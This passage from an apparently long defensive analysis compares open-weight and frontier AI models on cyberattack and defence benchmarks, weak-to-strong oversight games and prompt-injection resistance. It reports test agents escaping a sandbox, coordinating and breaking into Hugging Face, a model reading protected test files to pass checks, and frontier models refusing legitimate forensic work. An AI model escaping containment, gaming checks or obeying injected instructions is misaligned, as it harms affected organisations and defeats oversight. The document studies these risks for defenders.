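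That difference is surprisingly large given that Kimi K3 was only about five points behind the best model on the general index. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain it. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so training data collected this way would include plenty of good programming but very little exploit writing. This is plausible, but the scores would look the same if Moonshot had simply not trained its model to write exploits. In either case, the weakness may be narrower than the ExploitBench score implies, and Kimi K3 may be less far behind on defensive tasks that the filters allow.

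Some closed models do just as badly on hard attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports results on a benchmark from Irregular, a company that tests models for leading developers, in which a model must carry out a complete attack. Anthropic's Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of its runs, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Opus 4.8 16.6%, while Meta's first Muse Spark completed none. Muse Spark was only about four points behind the leader on the general index in May, so a defender who chose it from that index could have expected to lose much less capability.

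### The jump in April 2026

Most estimates of the lag compare open-weight models with closed ones released before April 2026, when the frontier advanced sharply. For one of these estimates, the AI safety firm Lyptus Research applied METR's time-horizon method to cyberattacks. The firm used 291 tasks and worked with ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The best models at the time, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, solved half of the tasks that take an expert about three hours.

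Open-weight models were 5.7 months behind the frontier. The model in question was GLM-5, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, according to a copy of the AI newsletter *Import AI 452* on 4o4-ai.pages.dev. By coincidence, the frontier's time horizon for attacks had also been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so GLM-5 was one doubling behind and could manage tasks of roughly an hour and a half.

These horizons depend heavily on the token budget. Raising the budget from two million to ten million tokens increased GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. A tight limit can understate a strong model's advantage if it stops the model partway through a long task that a weaker model could not finish with any budget. AISI found no such effect when it tested a larger budget on its narrow tasks, perhaps because few of them take very long.

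No model had completed The Last Ones before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview did so in three runs out of ten and GPT-5.5 in two. Most of the roughly fifteen benchmarks in the Cyber ECI, Epoch AI's index for cyber work, test how well a model can build exploits. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

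Some commentators had called Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 equals. Epoch AI gives two possible reasons. Several testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, and many of the available benchmarks were too easy to show a difference between the models. Harder benchmarks such as ExploitBench did show a difference.

The jump explains how CAISI could find GLM-5.2 only four months behind the frontier but far behind in capability. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from February, but in April the best models became able to do things that February's models could rarely do, such as turning a browser flaw into full control. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump.

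In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a better open-weight model. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranked it first among open-weight models on the Cyber ECI, at the level the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier. Counting back from the announcement gives January or February, so GLM-5.3 too was probably still below Mythos Preview.

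Even so, GLM-5.3 could do real damage. According to a late-October report from Epoch AI, the model exploited the delay between the publication of a security fix for the Firefox browser and the update that delivers it to users. It turned these fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and a victim would have had to click only once. In July, Kimi K3 also received the fixes for its 41 flaws but completed no exploit, though its test used a different browser and different conditions.

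Epoch AI's later article, *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, describes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as another very large leap above the earlier trend. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 100% on ExploitBench in September, up from GPT-5.6 Sol's 78.5%, according to *GPT-6 Astra Scored 100% on an AI Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Goryachev, 2026). Because scores can't go above 100%, open-weight models will appear to close the gap on ExploitBench as they improve, even if the best closed models are improving just as fast.

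### Nearly level on some tasks

In the autumn of 2026, open-weight models performed close to or better than closed ones in several tests. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, had both kinds attack two simulated corporate networks. According to a press account by the-geek.ru, a DeepSeek model achieved 73% of the objectives on average and OpenAI's model achieved 81%. The OpenAI model was available only through Daybreak, a programme for trusted security partners. A Vals AI researcher concluded that open models were starting to catch up with the best restricted ones.

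The average combines very different results from two networks. In one, the model had to break into a company through its public website. In the other, it had to break into one company to reach a second. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian article based on WIRED's reporting, says that OpenAI's model met 27 of the 31 objectives (87%) in the two-company attack and DeepSeek's open-weight model met 21 (68%), a gap of 19 points. If the published averages give both networks equal weight, DeepSeek's model scored about 78% on the easier network and OpenAI's about 75%.

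OpenAI's model may also not have been its strongest. Mediafax identifies it as a version of GPT-6 Sol, but Daybreak also offers security-trained models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports that in the previous generation, such a model beat the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol at finding serious new flaws and judging their severity.

Vals AI also runs a benchmark for finding and patching flaws, on which the models are closer together. In the November 2026 edition of *CyberBench* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 73.7%, a Daybreak model 73.0% and GPT-6 Sol 78.0%. GPT-6 Astra came near the bottom with 41.1%, but refusals, which Vals AI counts as failures, probably account for much of that low score. AISI and CAISI, by contrast, switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. Tests with safeguards on give a fair idea of what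 an ordinary customer can get from a model, but they understate what a rogue system could do once it had escaped those restrictions.

Open-weight models did even better on web applications with planted flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a November test by the Israeli company A Security, in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, more than any of five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. A Security had created the applications for the test, so no model could have seen them in training. But its software divided the work among four AI agents and gave each model a list of 100 leads to follow, so the models had less need to plan an attack themselves.

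A comparison of two closed models shows how easily short tests can hide a difference. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol were fairly close on individual challenges. Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, against Sol's 94%, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, against 85%. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results for both models on a hardened network with no deliberately planted way in, called Zero Energy. Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none. A defender who kept Sol because it was only six points behind on network attacks would have badly underestimated the difference.

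An open-weight model can therefore be nearly as good as a frontier model at following up leads in a web application, patching a crash or breaking into a simple network. It is far behind at building a complete exploit for well-protected software and at attacks that must get through many stages or move from one company to another. A single figure for the cyber gap would overstate it for the first group of tasks and understate it for the second, so defenders choosing a model need to know which group their own work resembles.

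### Attacks without anyone defending

Nearly all these tests measure attack, and only one of the benchmarks in the Cyber ECI, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, is explicitly about defence. In it, a model reads reports about real threats and writes rules for spotting them in a computer's logs. The index can rank models by how dangerous they would be as attackers, but it provides little evidence of how well they would notice an intruder.

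The simulated networks also lack active defenders. Nobody responds to an attack on The Last Ones, and a model faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. Zero Energy is more realistic because its computers run automatic protection, but Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that it had no security staff or AI system to respond to incidents. AISI had also turned off a Windows protection that worked poorly in the simulation, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

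Live defenders could change the results considerably. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours, which would give a staffed security team time to notice something. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. In Irregular's evasion tests, Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, so the newer model was not noticeably better at staying hidden, even though it was much better at breaking in.

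Attack scores are most informative about defence where a defender has to do what an attacker does. A security team that looks for flaws in its own software benefits from a model that can write exploits, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than earlier models. Finding the flaw may need less ability. The start-up AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Other defensive work, such as watching logs or locking a stolen account, involves no exploits, so a low ExploitBench score is poor evidence that a model would do it badly.

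## Which defensive jobs can a weaker model do against a stronger attacker?

Weaker models do best at jobs where a computer can check the answer, such as proving that a reported flaw exists or testing whether a patch has closed it. They do much worse at finding all the flaws in a program. In an August 2026 test, the best model missed 41% of the flaws and the best open-weight model missed 76%. Few public tests cover sorting alerts or reconstructing a break-in. Attackers can also hide instructions in text that a defending model reads, and some weaker models follow such instructions far more often than the leading models do.

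### Finding flaws

To find a flaw, a model has to read code, often across several files, and notice that something is wrong or missing. Semgrep, which sells code-checking software, tests this with a type of flaw called an insecure direct object reference, where a web application hands over a record without checking whom it belongs to. A customer who changes the record number in a web address might then see a stranger's account. The flaw is hard to spot because the problem is a missing check, so no line of the code looks dangerous.

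Semgrep ranks models by a score called F1, which combines two others. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real. Recall is the share of real flaws that the model reports, so the miss rate is 100% minus recall. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A model with 81.6% precision and 13.9% recall has an F1 of 23.8%, although the ordinary average would be about 48%.

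Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) reports that the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 39% at finding flaws, against 37% for the best Claude set-up, Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's own coding software. Newer Claude models scored 28%. GLM-5.2 had only a simple harness and a prompt that described the flaw and suggested how to search, and it cost about $0.17 per flaw found. But it was an exception among the open-weight models, as the other four scored between 17% and 23%.

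The two-point lead over Opus 4.6 means little. Semgrep warned that the result came from one task, one dataset and one run, and the Claude models ran in a different harness. In new results from Semgrep's August 2026 post on GLM-5.3, GLM-5.2 scored 12 points lower. The table shows some of those results, with recall converted into a miss rate.

| Model | Kind | F1 | Precision | Miss rate | Cost per real flaw found |
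|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Best in the test | 65.6% | 74.1% | 41.2% | $0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Closed | 48.0% | 78.8% | 65.5% | $0.08 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 36.9% | 76.3% | 75.6% | $0.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Older generation | 36.4% | 80.0% | 76.5% | $0.66 |
| Grok 4.6 | Rival developer's | 31.7% | 76.7% | 80.0% | $0.21 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 26.8% | 82.6% | 84.0% | $0.23 |
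| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | 23.8% | 81.6% | 86.1% | $0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Older generation | 23.6% | 68.0% | 85.7% | $1.04 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Open-weight | 12.5% | 88.9% | 93.3% | $0.02 |

Opus 5, which Anthropic had not yet released in June, was almost 29 points ahead of the best open-weight model, a gap far larger than the change in GLM-5.2's score between the two tests. The weaker models were usually right when they reported a flaw, but they left most flaws unreported. Older Claude models did no better than the open-weight ones. The cheapest model with reasonable results was another closed one, GPT-5.6 Luna, which found two and a half times as many flaws as GLM-5.3 at about half the cost per flaw.

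The flaws that matter most to a defender are those that only the attacker can find. Opus 5 found 58.8% of the flaws and GLM-5.3 found 13.9%. The best case for a defender using GLM-5.3 is that Opus 5 found all the same flaws. Even then, an attacker using Opus 5 would know about a further 45% of all the flaws in the code.

Weaker models got a better result in a test by the security company Hacktron. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini ran eight models in the same harness on Fider, an open-source application for collecting user feedback. The models had to rediscover 15 flaws that Fider's maintainers had already fixed. The maintainers published the fixes after the models' training ended, and the models had no internet access, so they could not have seen the answers.

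GPT-5.5 found 11 of the 15 flaws, including all seven serious ones (those Hacktron rated critical or high in severity). DeepSeek V4 found eight flaws, six of them serious, and GLM-5.2 found seven, five of them serious. Kimi K2.7 found four of the serious flaws and MiniMax M3 found two. All four open-weight models missed a critical flaw that let an outsider take over an account without logging in, which only GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash caught. Pedhapati and colleagues think catching it required some careful reasoning and specific knowledge of the programming language Go.

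With so few serious flaws, one lucky find changes a model's miss rate by 14 percentage points. Fider is also a small application, and Hacktron sells security tests that use this harness, just as Semgrep sells the software that took the top two places in its June test. Both companies benefit if customers believe that the harness matters more than the model. But independent developers report similar results. Iozzo's *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* found that open-weight models trailed Anthropic's Opus on harder software but that a good harness closed most of the gap. One of them, GLM-5.1, matched Opus throughout, although it shares its base model with the less successful GLM-5. Its advantage over GLM-5 came from later training, so a developer can apparently make a model much better at this job without building a new one from scratch.

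Opus 4.8 found six flaws in Hacktron's test, fewer than DeepSeek V4 or GLM-5.2. Hacktron suspects that safety restrictions limited the model, or that it identified real flaws but then dismissed them. If restrictions were the cause, the result understates what a rogue system could do.

### The flaws that every model misses

*Grounded or Gamed?* (2026) reports that in July Semgrep had five models scan the most difficult of its test programs five times each. The program contained 27 real flaws, and a typical scan by any of the models found about four. The two closed models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found almost the same four each time. The open-weight models were less consistent and found some flaws in only one or two of the five scans. But over all five scans they found more: seven for Kimi K2.7, six for GLM-5.2 and five for MiniMax M3.

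All five models together found eight flaws, only one more than Kimi K2.7 alone, and Semgrep concludes that combining models adds very little. But for a defender already using Opus 4.8, adding Kimi K2.7 would have raised the number of flaws found from four to seven. The weaker model helped because it guessed more widely. Semgrep did not count false alarms in this part of the study, so the extra finds may have come with more false alarms to check.

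None of the models found the other 19 flaws. In about half of these, the missing check involved several parts of the program. The rest were surprisingly simple. The models found the flaw when the program failed to check who was downloading a file, a standard example in programming tutorials, but missed the same mistake where the program handled documents or saved prompts. Models from different developers may therefore miss the same flaws if they were trained on the same tutorials.

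### Confirming a flaw and repairing it

To confirm a reported flaw by triggering it, a model has to work out which input reaches the faulty code and write a program that sends it. A weaker model can try this many times without anyone having to judge its reasoning, because each attempt either produces the expected error or doesn't.

GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark in which models find flaws and confirm them by triggering errors. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports scores of 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, ran these tests itself. Axios reports that the company trained the model on cyber tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding flaws.

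The type of flaw may explain why this result differs from Semgrep's test, where GLM-5.3 missed 86% of flaws. A missing permission check triggers no error, because the program runs as written. Training by trial and error works well when the computer can signal success, so it may have taught GLM-5.3 much less about flaws that trigger no error. A defender could reasonably use such a model to look for crashes but not to review who has access to what.

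Turning a confirmed flaw into a break-in is harder. Drew Dennison, Semgrep's chief technology officer, told SC Media that writing working exploits at scale was the real strength of Anthropic's Mythos and that "Nothing open-weight is close to that." He said this before GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into exploits, so his claim may now be too strong. Frontier models' lead in building exploits matters less to a defender than to an attacker, because a crash, or a script that fetches another user's record, is usually enough reason to repair a flaw. A full exploit becomes important when a team has more flaws than it can repair and needs to know which are most dangerous.

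To repair a flaw, a model must understand what the program should do and change it without breaking anything else. CAISI's results on SWE-Bench Verified are only a rough guide to this ability, because the benchmark consists of faults reported in 12 public software projects and is not specifically about security. Software repaired by GLM-5.2 failed more than twice as many of the relevant tests as software repaired by Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 was even further behind on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, so the public benchmark may make the weaker model look better than it is. Later results from Vals AI are more encouraging, because an open-weight DeepSeek model came within about four points of GPT-6 Sol at finding and patching flaws.

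A defender can check a patch by rerunning the program's tests and repeating the attack that used to work. Weaker models can also help check patches. In its July study, Semgrep repaired flaws that the models had reported, then had the same models scan the code again. No model reported the repaired flaws again. The models also did not flag almost any of the code that looked flawed but contained the right check. For flaws they could recognise, the open-weight models were as good as the closed ones at telling whether the flaw had been fixed.

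A model may find a way to pass automatic checks without doing the job. According to Semgrep, Z.ai disclosed that GLM-5.2 did this more often in training than its predecessor, for example by reading protected test files or downloading the reference solutions. A team that uses such a model to write patches should keep the tests where the model can't read them.

### Sorting alerts and reconstructing an attack

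Sorting alerts requires quick, consistent judgement about a very large number of events, almost all of them harmless. Suppose a network produces 10,000 alerts a day, ten of them from a real attack. A model that flags nine of the ten but also 1% of the harmless alerts leaves the staff with 109 to examine. A better model that flags the same nine but only 0.1% of the harmless alerts leaves them with 19. Both models miss one real alert, but an overworked team is more likely to overlook a real attack among 109 alerts than among 19.

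Weaker models achieved a precision of around 80% in Semgrep's test, but that doesn't predict how well they would find attacks in logs, because real attacks are far rarer there than flaws were in the test programs. Even so, the weaker model in this example removed almost 99% of the alerts. If it is cheap enough to read everything, it can pass the remaining alerts to a stronger model or a person.

Some signs of an attack are so obvious that little intelligence is needed to catch them. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes an incident at AISI in which AI agents under test attacked real people and systems. On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the source and destination of internet traffic. The team began to review the agents' activity within minutes and contained the incident within about an hour. An ordinary rule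 that flags Tor traffic could have caught the transfer, however capable the agents were. But the agents had already done harm by then, and a more careful attacker would avoid such an obvious route.

AISI then had to review 122 test runs containing more than 212,000 messages, or about 1,700 per run. Reconstructing an attack from records like these requires keeping track of many small clues and working out which event caused which. Weaker models would find this hard if they failed in AISI's simulated network because they lost track of a long plan.

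The little direct evidence is more favourable. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that Graphistry, which sells software for investigating data, found GLM-5.2 about equal to leading American models at security investigations. Graphistry's researchers also suggested that GLM-5.2 may be an unauthorised distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, did not respond to Axios' request for comment. If the researchers are right, using GLM-5.2 would give a defender less independence than one would expect from a model with a different maker.

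### How a difference in skill affects the odds

In most of these tests, the code or the records stay the same while the model works. A rogue system would react to what the defender does, so the result depends on the skill of both sides. Elo ratings are one way to describe this. If the opponent's rating is d points higher than the defender's, the formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

In a game without draws, the expected score is the defender's chance of winning. Equal players each have a 50% chance. When the attacker is 100 Elo points ahead, the defender's chance is 1/(1 + 10^(100/400)), or about 36%. It falls to 24% at 200 points and 9% at 400.

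A model that is rated 400 points higher in general ability may have a larger or smaller advantage at a particular task, so Engels rated the two separately. The general ratings came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Engels also gave each model two ratings for each game, one as the guard, which tries to maintain oversight, and one as the opponent, which tries to defeat that oversight.

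A model's rating in a game follows a curve with three parts. It is flat while the model is too weak to play properly, then rises with general ability, and becomes flat again once the model plays as well as the game allows. The rising part is roughly a straight line. If the guard's general rating is x and the opponent's is D points higher, their ratings in the game are

guard = a + m·x

opponent = b + n·(x + D)

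The difference that goes into the Elo formula is then

d = (b − a) + (n − m)·x + n·D

Here m and n are the slopes of the two lines, which show how much each side gains from greater general capability. The gap D appears only in the last term, so its effect depends on the opponent's slope, n. Suppose D is 400 and both sides have the same line. With a slope of 1, the opponent is also 400 points ahead in the game, and the guard wins 9% of the time. With a slope of one half, the lead shrinks to 200 points and the guard wins 24% of the time. If the slope is 1 but the rules give the guard a 300-point head start, the guard wins 36% of the time.

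### Why a weak overseer does better in some games

The four games had very different lines. The last column of the table gives the success rates at a gap of 400 points.

| Game | The guard's task | Guard's gain from general ability | Opponent's gain from general ability | Guard's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy through discussion | Large | Smaller | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Clear | Almost none | 51.7% |
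| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden malicious change in a program | Small | Large | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | Clear | Almost none | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate makes it look much safer than it is. A judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while a guard who acts at random in the other games almost never wins.

Still, the lines for Debate suggest that a defender could improve the result by improving the judge, even if the systems under supervision kept getting stronger. More capable judges made better decisions, while more capable debaters did not win more often, presumably because they faced equally capable opponents. On one of the four sets of questions, however, more capable judges were hardly any better.

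Code review showed the opposite pattern. More capable opponents won more often, and more capable guards did only slightly better than weaker ones. To win, an opponent had to insert a change that passed the program's original tests, produced a wrong result on a chosen input and escaped the guard's notice. More capable opponents won more often because they were better at meeting the first two requirements. Among changes that met both, those written by more capable models were no more likely to escape the guard.

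This result is encouraging for weak code reviewers, but it comes from short, simple programs. In a real project, an attacker could spread a malicious change over several files. Engels also notes that many of the changes in the game would have been obvious to a person. The opponents' gains may also level off, because a model that already writes working changes every time can't get better at that.

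Engels calculated the success rates in the table from the fitted lines, assuming that those lines never flatten out. But in the code-review games the models played, even the strongest opponents won only about half the time against the weakest guards. The 10% rate may therefore be too pessimistic for models like those in the study.

In another respect, the rates are too optimistic, because they assume that the defender uses a chain of models. A trusted weak model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, until one is strong enough to oversee the target. The calculation uses the number of steps that gives the best result, and every step has to succeed. A defender who has only one weak model and must oversee the target directly can't do better than these rates and will often do worse.

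The opponents in all four games were also ordinary models told to play the role. A system with its own reasons to deceive its overseer might behave differently. In the escape story, stronger models used much the same strategies as weaker ones, which may be why they did not escape more often.

Defenders should choose forms of oversight in which the overseer starts with an advantage and the attacker gains little from being clever. For example, a team that accepts only short programs with a full set of tests leaves an untrusted model fewer places to hide harmful code than a team that accepts large changes across many files.

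### Instructions hidden in the evidence

A defending model has to read emails, documents and logs, some of which an intruder may have written. In an attack called agent hijacking or indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in this material for the model to follow. A hijacked defender is worse than an incompetent one, because the attacker may be able to use its permissions to unlock accounts or delete files.

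Some weaker models have been very easy to hijack. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported in September 2025 that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords.

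The announcement also quotes the US commerce secretary as saying that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous, so a reader might suspect political influence. But the same office later reported a much better result for another Chinese model. In July 2026, CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on GLM-5.2, using emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded. It then used an automated system to tailor attacks to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models in the test but fewer than the closed American ones. The tailored attacks covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it, but they are still the more relevant test, because a rogue system would adapt its attacks to the model it was attacking.

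More capable models are not always more resistant to hijacking. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest run by the company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) worked. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though both come from leading developers. To count as successful, an attack also had to leave no trace in the model's final answer, so a user who read only that answer would not have noticed it.

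Small differences in these rates matter when an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, ten attempts would hijack the most resistant model about 5% of the time and the least resistant one 59% of the time. After a hundred attempts, the figures would be 39% and almost 100%. A defender choosing a second model should therefore test how well each candidate resists hijacking rather than pick the one with the highest general score.

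A stronger attacker is also better at finding wording that persuades its target. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) studied a related kind of attack, in which one model tries to talk another into ignoring its safety rules. Across more than 600 pairs of models, more capable attackers succeeded more often, and success rates fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A frontier-level rogue system would have this advantage over a weaker defender.

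Attacks also carry over from one model to another. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks which worked on the more resistant models in Gray Swan's contest were particularly likely to work on less resistant ones, but not the reverse. This is a serious problem for a defensive portfolio because a rogue system could practise on copies of itself. If it is among the more resistant models, whatever fools its copies may also fool the other defenders, so models that overlook different flaws could still fail together.

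Limiting what a weaker model may do reduces the damage if an attacker takes control of it. A model that can read logs and send reports, but can't change passwords or delete anything, is much less useful to the attacker. The attacker could still make it leave something out of a report, so a second model or a person needs to check some of the same records.

### What favours each side

A defender usually has more information about its own systems than an outside attacker does, including the source code, records of normal activity and a list of every address at which its applications accept requests. Semgrep's harness starts by compiling such a list and pointing the model at each address. GPT-5.5 scored 61% with this harness and 20% with OpenAI's general coding software. The defender's information advantage disappears for open-source software, which anyone can read.

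A long attack also gives the defender many chances to notice something. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, like AISI's simulated one, and a weak defender has a 10% chance of noticing each step. If those chances are independent, the defender will notice at least one step 97% of the time. A stronger defender with a 20% chance per step would do so 99.9% of the time, so for a single organisation the weaker model seems almost as good.

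The attacker, however, can choose among many targets and may need only one success. If the same rogue system attacks 100 organisations separately, it has a 97% chance of getting past at least one of them unnoticed if they all use the weak defence, and about an 8% chance if they all use the stronger one. A loss in capability that each organisation would reasonably accept on its own can therefore be very harmful to them as a group.

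Both calculations assume the chances are independent, which favours the defender within a single network. If a weak model doesn't recognise the attacker's method, it will miss all 32 steps. A clever attacker would look for such a method, just as it would look for missing permission checks in the parts of a program that models tend to overlook.

How much one successful attack matters depends on whether the defender can undo it. Staff can reset a stolen password or restore a damaged computer from a backup. But if a rogue AI system copies its parameters to a computer outside its developer's control, discovering this an hour later may be too late. Weaker models are therefore a better choice for watching systems where staff have time to reverse the damage than for guarding the few places where one missed attack would cause permanent damage.

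## Can defenders use the strongest model when they need it?

A strong model doesn't help a defender if it refuses the task. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company first tried commercial frontier models, but they refused to analyse much of the evidence, so its staff switched to GLM-5.2, a weaker open-weight model. One of the attacking models had never been released by OpenAI, so no defender could have used it. In an emergency, the capability gap that matters is between the attacker's model and the best model the defender can use for the task.

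CAISI's exploit-building scores show roughly how large the capability gap can be. If an attacker has Mythos Preview (57.2%) and a defender pays for Opus 4.8 (38.1%), the gap is 19 points. If Opus 4.8 refuses and the defender falls back on GLM-5.2 (21.4%), the gap grows to 36 points. The refusal causes the extra 17 points. Keeping GLM-5.2 ready does not reduce the defender's capability, because without it the defender would have no model for the job.

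### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents have to exploit software flaws. OpenAI (2026) says it ran the test without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox with no direct internet access. On 8 July, agents began leaving messages for one another on a server that supplied software packages. They also reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the server's software.

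*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The three investigators, from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials (keys that give access to an account) exposed online. The next day, a Saturday, agents uploaded malicious datasets that made Hugging Face's servers reveal secrets and then run the agents' commands. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents went from running code in one small part of the system to controlling several clusters (groups of servers) in under 13 hours. By Monday they had also downloaded four private code repositories.

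Ordinary mistakes helped the agents. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (noze, 2026), a summary of Hugging Face's detailed report, describes a configuration error that let one stolen credential control several clusters. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents, and Forlini (2026) notes in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of these actions failed. The agents succeeded partly because they could try so many things so quickly.

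Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI with the first detection. The company's monitoring system uses an unnamed language model to separate real signs of an attack from everyday noise. But the detection came late. According to noze, several security tools had raised alerts during the attack, but nobody gave them enough priority or connected them in time. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that serious alerts reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. That change suggests the company lost more time to poor handling of alerts over a weekend than to a lack of capable models.

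### What GLM-5.2 contributed

To find out what the agents had done, Hugging Face's staff submitted real attack commands and malicious code to frontier models through commercial services. The providers' filters blocked these requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face identified the models in a later report as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

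The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers. Agents built on the model worked through more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstructed the order of the attack, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. The attackers had split up, scrambled and compressed their data, so part of the work was decoding it. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter as many stolen secrets as the team found after decoding. The team used a quantised copy of GLM-5.2, which stores the model's parameters less precisely to save memory, so even a reduced version of a weaker model was good enough. Hosting the model also kept the attackers' data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

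The case is good evidence that a weaker model can help investigate a large, real attack. It doesn't show how much a frontier model would have added, because Hugging Face's estimate compares the time GLM-5.2 took with the time such work usually takes, and nobody knows what the model missed. OpenAI's own investigation provides a partial check. On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials it had found, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. But Hugging Face was also replacing credentials as a precaution, so GLM-5.2's analysis may not be the only reason those two had been replaced.

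Forensic work is also easier for a weaker model in some ways, because the logs don't change and staff can repeat an analysis or check a conclusion against the original records. By the time that work began, though, the intruder had taken credentials and moved between clusters over a weekend. GLM-5.2 could help staff decide which keys to replace and which servers to rebuild, but it couldn't recover data that the agents had copied.

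### Did GLM-5.2 stop the attack?

Some press reports described a larger role for GLM-5.2 than Hugging Face did. Forlini (2026) wrote in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that the company had used GLM-5.2 "to detect the attack and understand its scope". CNA wrote that the model helped to "rein in a rogue agent". Sherman (2026) also credits the model with detection and response in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*.

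Hugging Face's disclosure mentions GLM-5.2 only in connection with log analysis. It lists the steps that removed the intruder separately and does not credit a model with any of them. OpenAI's first statement says Hugging Face's "security team and agents" stopped the activity, so AI may also have helped with containment, but the statement does not name the model those agents used.

The defenders may not have been the main reason the attack died down. Activity had dropped from 7,677 actions on 11 July to 3,892 on 12 July, before Hugging Face cut off network access. The agents' last recorded action came after the cutoff, on the afternoon of 13 July. But by the morning of 12 July, many of their test runs had ended, including those of all the central coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. The agents had also found little that helped with their original aim. A rogue system with no time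 limit might have kept going.

### What the agents wanted

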